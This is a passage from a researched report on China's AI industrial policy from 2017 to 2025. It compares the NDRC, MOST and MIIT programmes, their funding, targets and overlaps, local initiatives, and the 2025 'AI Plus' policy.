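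Peking University was still using the old title for its laboratory in a brochure from August 2026, though a university may keep a well-known name in its brochures after the official one has changed. The laboratory had grown by then, with centres for machine learning, transport and visual analysis. The brochure also covers university research institutes in Chongqing and Changsha. The later status of Baidu's laboratory and the one in Hefei is harder to establish.

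## The commission under the 2017 national AI plan, and since

In July 2017, about half a year after the commission approved its AI laboratories, the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 national AI plan). It ran to 2030, whereas the 2016 AI plan ended in 2018, and it covered defence, schools and the courts as well as industry.

### Goals to 2030

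The plan sets goals for three dates. The figures below come from the English text by Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017), *Full Translation*.

| Year | China's standing in AI | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
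| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and uses | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, and the capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More complete laws and norms |

The 2016 AI plan did not discuss risks from AI itself. The 2017 plan lists several, including lost jobs, violations of privacy and problems for existing law, and commits the government to "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. It proposes holding designers accountable and supervising how people use their systems. It also calls for methods of testing AI and for safety laws on self-driving cars and service robots, the two applications it describes as closest to ready.

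The 2017 plan mentions the 2016 AI plan once, in a passage on the foundations China already had. It describes the earlier plan as "issued and implemented", although that plan still had almost a year and a half to run.

### An office inside the science ministry

A Party and government leading group on science and technology reform was to coordinate the plan. MOST was to run the new research programme with other departments and house an office to carry out the plan day to day. MOST is the only ministry named in the plan's section on organisation.

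The office brought in 15 other agencies, including the commission. Three Chinese military organisations also had seats. Paul Triolo and Jimmy Goodrich date the office to September 2017 in New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), though their table of policy documents lists a November meeting that announced it.

In their part of Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), Triolo and Graham Webster gave a political explanation for MOST's lead role. They thought a "waning" MOST had driven the plan to keep itself relevant, and they pointed out that its text ties AI to virtually every other science programme of note. Triolo and Goodrich gave the more ordinary reason that MOST had overseen earlier research programmes behind some of the technology and controlled most of the central government's research money. Both explanations can be true, since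 a ministry with a long record in AI research could also have been trying to stay relevant.

Triolo and Goodrich thought the commission had kept most of its influence. They called other agencies "equally influential", especially the commission, because it helped set investment levels in high-tech sectors and could quickly give grants to AI companies at its own discretion. It also had a say over foreign investment in China and Chinese investment abroad. They gave no figures for the grants, but the commission's actions soon supported their claim that it could move quickly.

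### The call of October 2017

On 16 October 2017, less than three months after the national plan came out, the commission invited applications for Internet Plus, AI and digital economy projects to run in 2018. Applicants had to be registered in China and have strong research and development, according to USITO's *2018 Pilot Projects Announced in Internet Plus, AI, and Digital Economy*.

The AI annex to the call covers six topics: deep learning chips, an open-source software platform, face recognition, speech recognition, drones and service robots. All six fall within the 2016 AI plan, but the annex is far more specific than the plan. A face recognition system had to be at least 98% accurate when checking a person against one identity, and at least 85% accurate when searching among 200,000 identities. The winning speech platform had to serve at least 300 companies. A robot had to average 2,000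 hours between failures.

Many of the requirements concerned sales. A chip design had to ship at least a million units, and a drone maker had to sell at least 300,000 aircraft during the project. These requirements made the commission's projects a way to expand production, and a university laboratory with a good prototype could hardly have met them without a large manufacturer.

The AI annex doesn't give the size of the grants. The digital economy annex gives more detail on conditions, though its rules applied only to that field. Most provinces could propose one project for each of the two main topics. Projects that had already received a similar central subsidy were ineligible, and applicants who submitted false documents risked legal penalties and a mark on their social credit record.

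#### What the 56 projects were

The commission's spokesperson, Yan Pengcheng, later announced 56 projects for 2018. CGTN's *China's Hi-Tech Development* makes clear that this total covers all three fields. The number of AI projects among them is unknown.

Even a full list might not settle the question, because the fields overlapped. The Internet Plus annex includes a cloud platform with at least 300,000 processor cores and 3,000 graphics or programmable chips, the sort of hardware that deep learning needs. Under the 2016 AI plan, this would have counted as a shared computing cluster for AI.

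The total cost is also unknown. If each of the 56 had received 30 million yuan, the amount of national funding planned for CloudWalk's platform the year before, the total would have been about 1.7 billion yuan. This figure only indicates the possible scale, since grants varied and most of the money may have gone to cloud computing and government data.

### The alliance and the "national team"

The 2016 AI plan had called for an AI industry alliance, and the commission announced one in the autumn of 2017. Triolo and Goodrich date the announcement to October in their text and November in their table. The alliance had more than 200 companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and the state telecoms carriers. The four agencies behind the 2016 plan were to oversee the alliance.

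The alliance was supposed to pool resources across the industry and build a public service platform. Triolo and Goodrich expected it to give ministries another channel to companies, but warned that similar alliances in other sectors had a mixed record, particularly in influencing policy.

In November 2017, MOST made a smaller and more visible selection, naming four companies to a "national team" and assigning each a field in which to build a platform open to others. Baidu was assigned self-driving vehicles, Alibaba city management, Tencent medical imaging and iFLYTEK speech. All four also had people on MOST's advisory committee. Baidu therefore held a title from the NDRC for its deep learning laboratory and another from MOST for self-driving vehicles.

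### Three ministries and the same products

MIIT published its own three-year plan for the AI industry in December 2017. The opening of the *Three-Year Action Plan for Promoting the Development of a New Generation Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2018–2020) presents it as a way to carry out the 2017 national AI plan and "Made in China 2025", the government's programme for upgrading manufacturing. The opening does not mention the commission's 2016 plan, which MIIT had co-signed and which still had a year to run.

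In 2018 MIIT used two contests to carry out its plan. In the first, each province could recommend up to about 15 projects that combined AI with the rest of the economy. The second, later that year, covered 16 named fields and a seventeenth for anything else. Under MIIT's work plan, experts would choose up to five entrants in each subfield, let them work towards targets for 2020, and then name up to three winners. The winners would get promotion and support, but MIIT promised no central grant in the work plan and instead encouraged local governments to help with money.

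MOST paid for research through the "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" programme. Its *2018 Project Application Guide* (2018) offered about 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks, with projects lasting three to five years. Seven tasks were in basic theory, seven in widely useful technologies, and two in sensors and chips. The guide allowed at most 39 projects, which would make the average grant about 22 million yuan. Theory projects needed no matching funds. Projects in widely useful technologies had to match each yuan of state money with at least one yuan from other sources, and chip projects with at least two.

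The three ministries were often after the same things.

| Field | NDRC call, 2017 | MIIT contest, 2018 | MOST programme, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | One design shipping at least 1 million units | Cloud chip doing 128 trillion operations a second | Shared instruction set, standards and a test chip |
| Drones | Camera mount accurate to 0.005 degrees; 300,000 sold | Camera mount accurate to 0.005 degrees | Sensing and control for unmanned craft of all kinds |
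| Speech | 97% accuracy in mixed Chinese and English | 96% average accuracy in Chinese | Picking out speech in complex surroundings |
| Robots | At least 10 models; 100,000 sold a year | Mass production of home and public service robots | Learning precise skills such as assembly |

The drone figures are the clearest case of duplication. Both the commission and MIIT wanted a camera mount accurate to 0.005 degrees, obstacle sensing in every direction, and automatic avoidance of other aircraft or closed airspace. One may have copied the other, or both may have taken the numbers from the same manufacturer.

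There was still a rough division of labour. MOST backed work that might take years to reach a product, the commission backed companies ready to sell in volume, and MIIT set technical targets and conferred recognition. None of the three documents requires an applicant to build on the results of another ministry's projects, although a chip could in principle have passed from one ministry to the next. A large company could reasonably have applied to all three.

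MOST's programme also contains the most work on the safety of AI itself. One theory task covers the security of neural networks and how to explain their output. Another covers systems that keep a person involved in decisions, partly to avoid a "loss of control" caused by the limits of the technology. The commission's AI annex has nothing comparable, though it requires drones to give way to other civil aircraft.

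The programme shrank in later rounds. MOST offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks in its guide for 2020, and 472 million for 16 in its guide for 2022. In the 2022 guide, it also encouraged teams to use Chinese hardware and software, which had become more pressing by then.

### Cars, credit and the wider economy, 2018–2019

The commission's most substantial AI policy of these years was about cars. In January 2018 it published a draft strategy for smart vehicles, with a target of half of new car sales by 2020. The commission and ten other agencies, including MOST, MIIT and the police and transport ministries, did not issue the final version until February 2020. That version moved the main goals to 2025, when China was to be mass-producing cars that drive themselves under certain conditions.

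The commission was clearly in charge of drafting the strategy, which also filled the gaps in the 2016 AI plan's vehicle project, including those on traffic law and liability. Eleven agencies negotiated for two years, which may have been necessary to achieve this.

In 2018 the commission also arranged credit through an agreement with the China Development Bank, a state lender, to put 100 billion yuan into the digital economy over five years, the news site Huanqiu reported. The sum can't be compared directly with MOST's AI programme for 2018, which was less than a hundredth of the size, because the agreement covered a far wider field. Its named priorities were big data, the Internet of Things, cloud computing and smart cities, and did not include AI.

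It is less certain who drafted the other major policy. In March 2019 a Party commission on reform, chaired by Xi Jinping, approved guiding opinions on joining AI with the "real economy", meaning industries that make goods or provide everyday services. The official account of the meeting names no drafting ministry. MIIT is a plausible candidate because it had run a contest under almost the same title a year earlier. The NDRC is another because it regularly works on policies that cut across many sectors. This evidence is not enough to credit either one.

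### Did the plans matter?

Triolo and Goodrich argued in 2018 that the government was "riding a wave" of private development already well under way. The national team is good evidence for this, since none of the four companies' projects was new and officials seemed keen to take credit for them. The commission's sales requirements also support their argument. In 2017 hardly any company except DJI, the Shenzhen firm that dominated the market for consumer drones, could have promised to sell 300,000 of them.

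The argument that the government followed the private sector is weaker for research that companies had less reason to fund. Triolo and Goodrich themselves identified academic theory and advanced chips as China's weak points, and noted that the government was targeting both. Nine of MOST's 16 tasks in 2018 were in theory or in sensors and chips. The argument therefore fits the commission's projects better than MOST's.

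Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in 2018 that a national plan of this kind works mainly as a signal to mayors and provincial leaders, who then use their governments' money, land and contracts to show that they are acting on it. In his view, the plan's results depend more on these officials than on the ministries in Beijing.

Plenty of local activity supports him. One development zone in Wuhan set up a fund of 200 million yuan a year to recruit AI talent, while MOST's 2018 round, spread over three to five years, comes to between 174 and 290 million yuan a year for the whole country. Jiangsu's industry department issued an AI plan in May 2018 that cites the national plan and MIIT's. Anhui's *Detailed Rules* for supporting the AI industry (2022) let companies claim up to half the research costs of an AI project, capped at 5 million yuan. Companies applied through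 the city development and reform commissions, the local counterparts of the NDRC, so the NDRC system had a role in AI policy even where MOST had the national lead.

In January 2018, Beijing announced an AI park in its Mentougou district. Triolo and Goodrich doubted it would matter, because it lacked major resources and companies preferred districts that already had other AI firms.

The best measurement comes from a study of government contracts by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They looked at Chinese facial recognition companies that worked for local police and other public security agencies. Companies whose contracts gave them access to more government data later developed more commercial software than those whose contracts gave them less. This supports Sheehan's view that local governments matter, and shows that the state could influence the industry as well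 as follow it. But the study measures the effect of contracts and data, and many of those contracts would probably have existed without any AI plan.

National totals are even harder to interpret. MIIT's figure for 2019, 51 billion yuan, was about a third of the goal for 2020. One of its institutes forecast 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025, three times that year's goal and more than the goal for 2030. Crediting the plan for the high forecast would mean also blaming it in part for the low 2019 figure. More likely, the targets were guesses about a market that the ministries did not control.

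### "AI Plus"

In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus", a policy of bringing AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The closing section makes the commission responsible for overall coordination, a job MOST had under the 2017 national AI plan. The lead on the use of AI across the economy has therefore returned to the commission. The commission has also gained tools it lacked in 2015. It oversees the National Data Administration, set up in 2023, and in March 2025 it announced a state venture capital fund, meant to draw in nearly a trillion yuan, with AI among its targets.

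Like Internet Plus, AI Plus applies one technology to a list of sectors, sets goals in stages, and leaves ministries and local governments to work out the details while the commission coordinates. AI was the last of eleven fields in the 2015 policy and is now the technology to be added to the others. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030, though it is hard to know what would count toward that rate. The Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for AI Plus to be carried out in full, and drafting five-year plans is the commission's oldest job.
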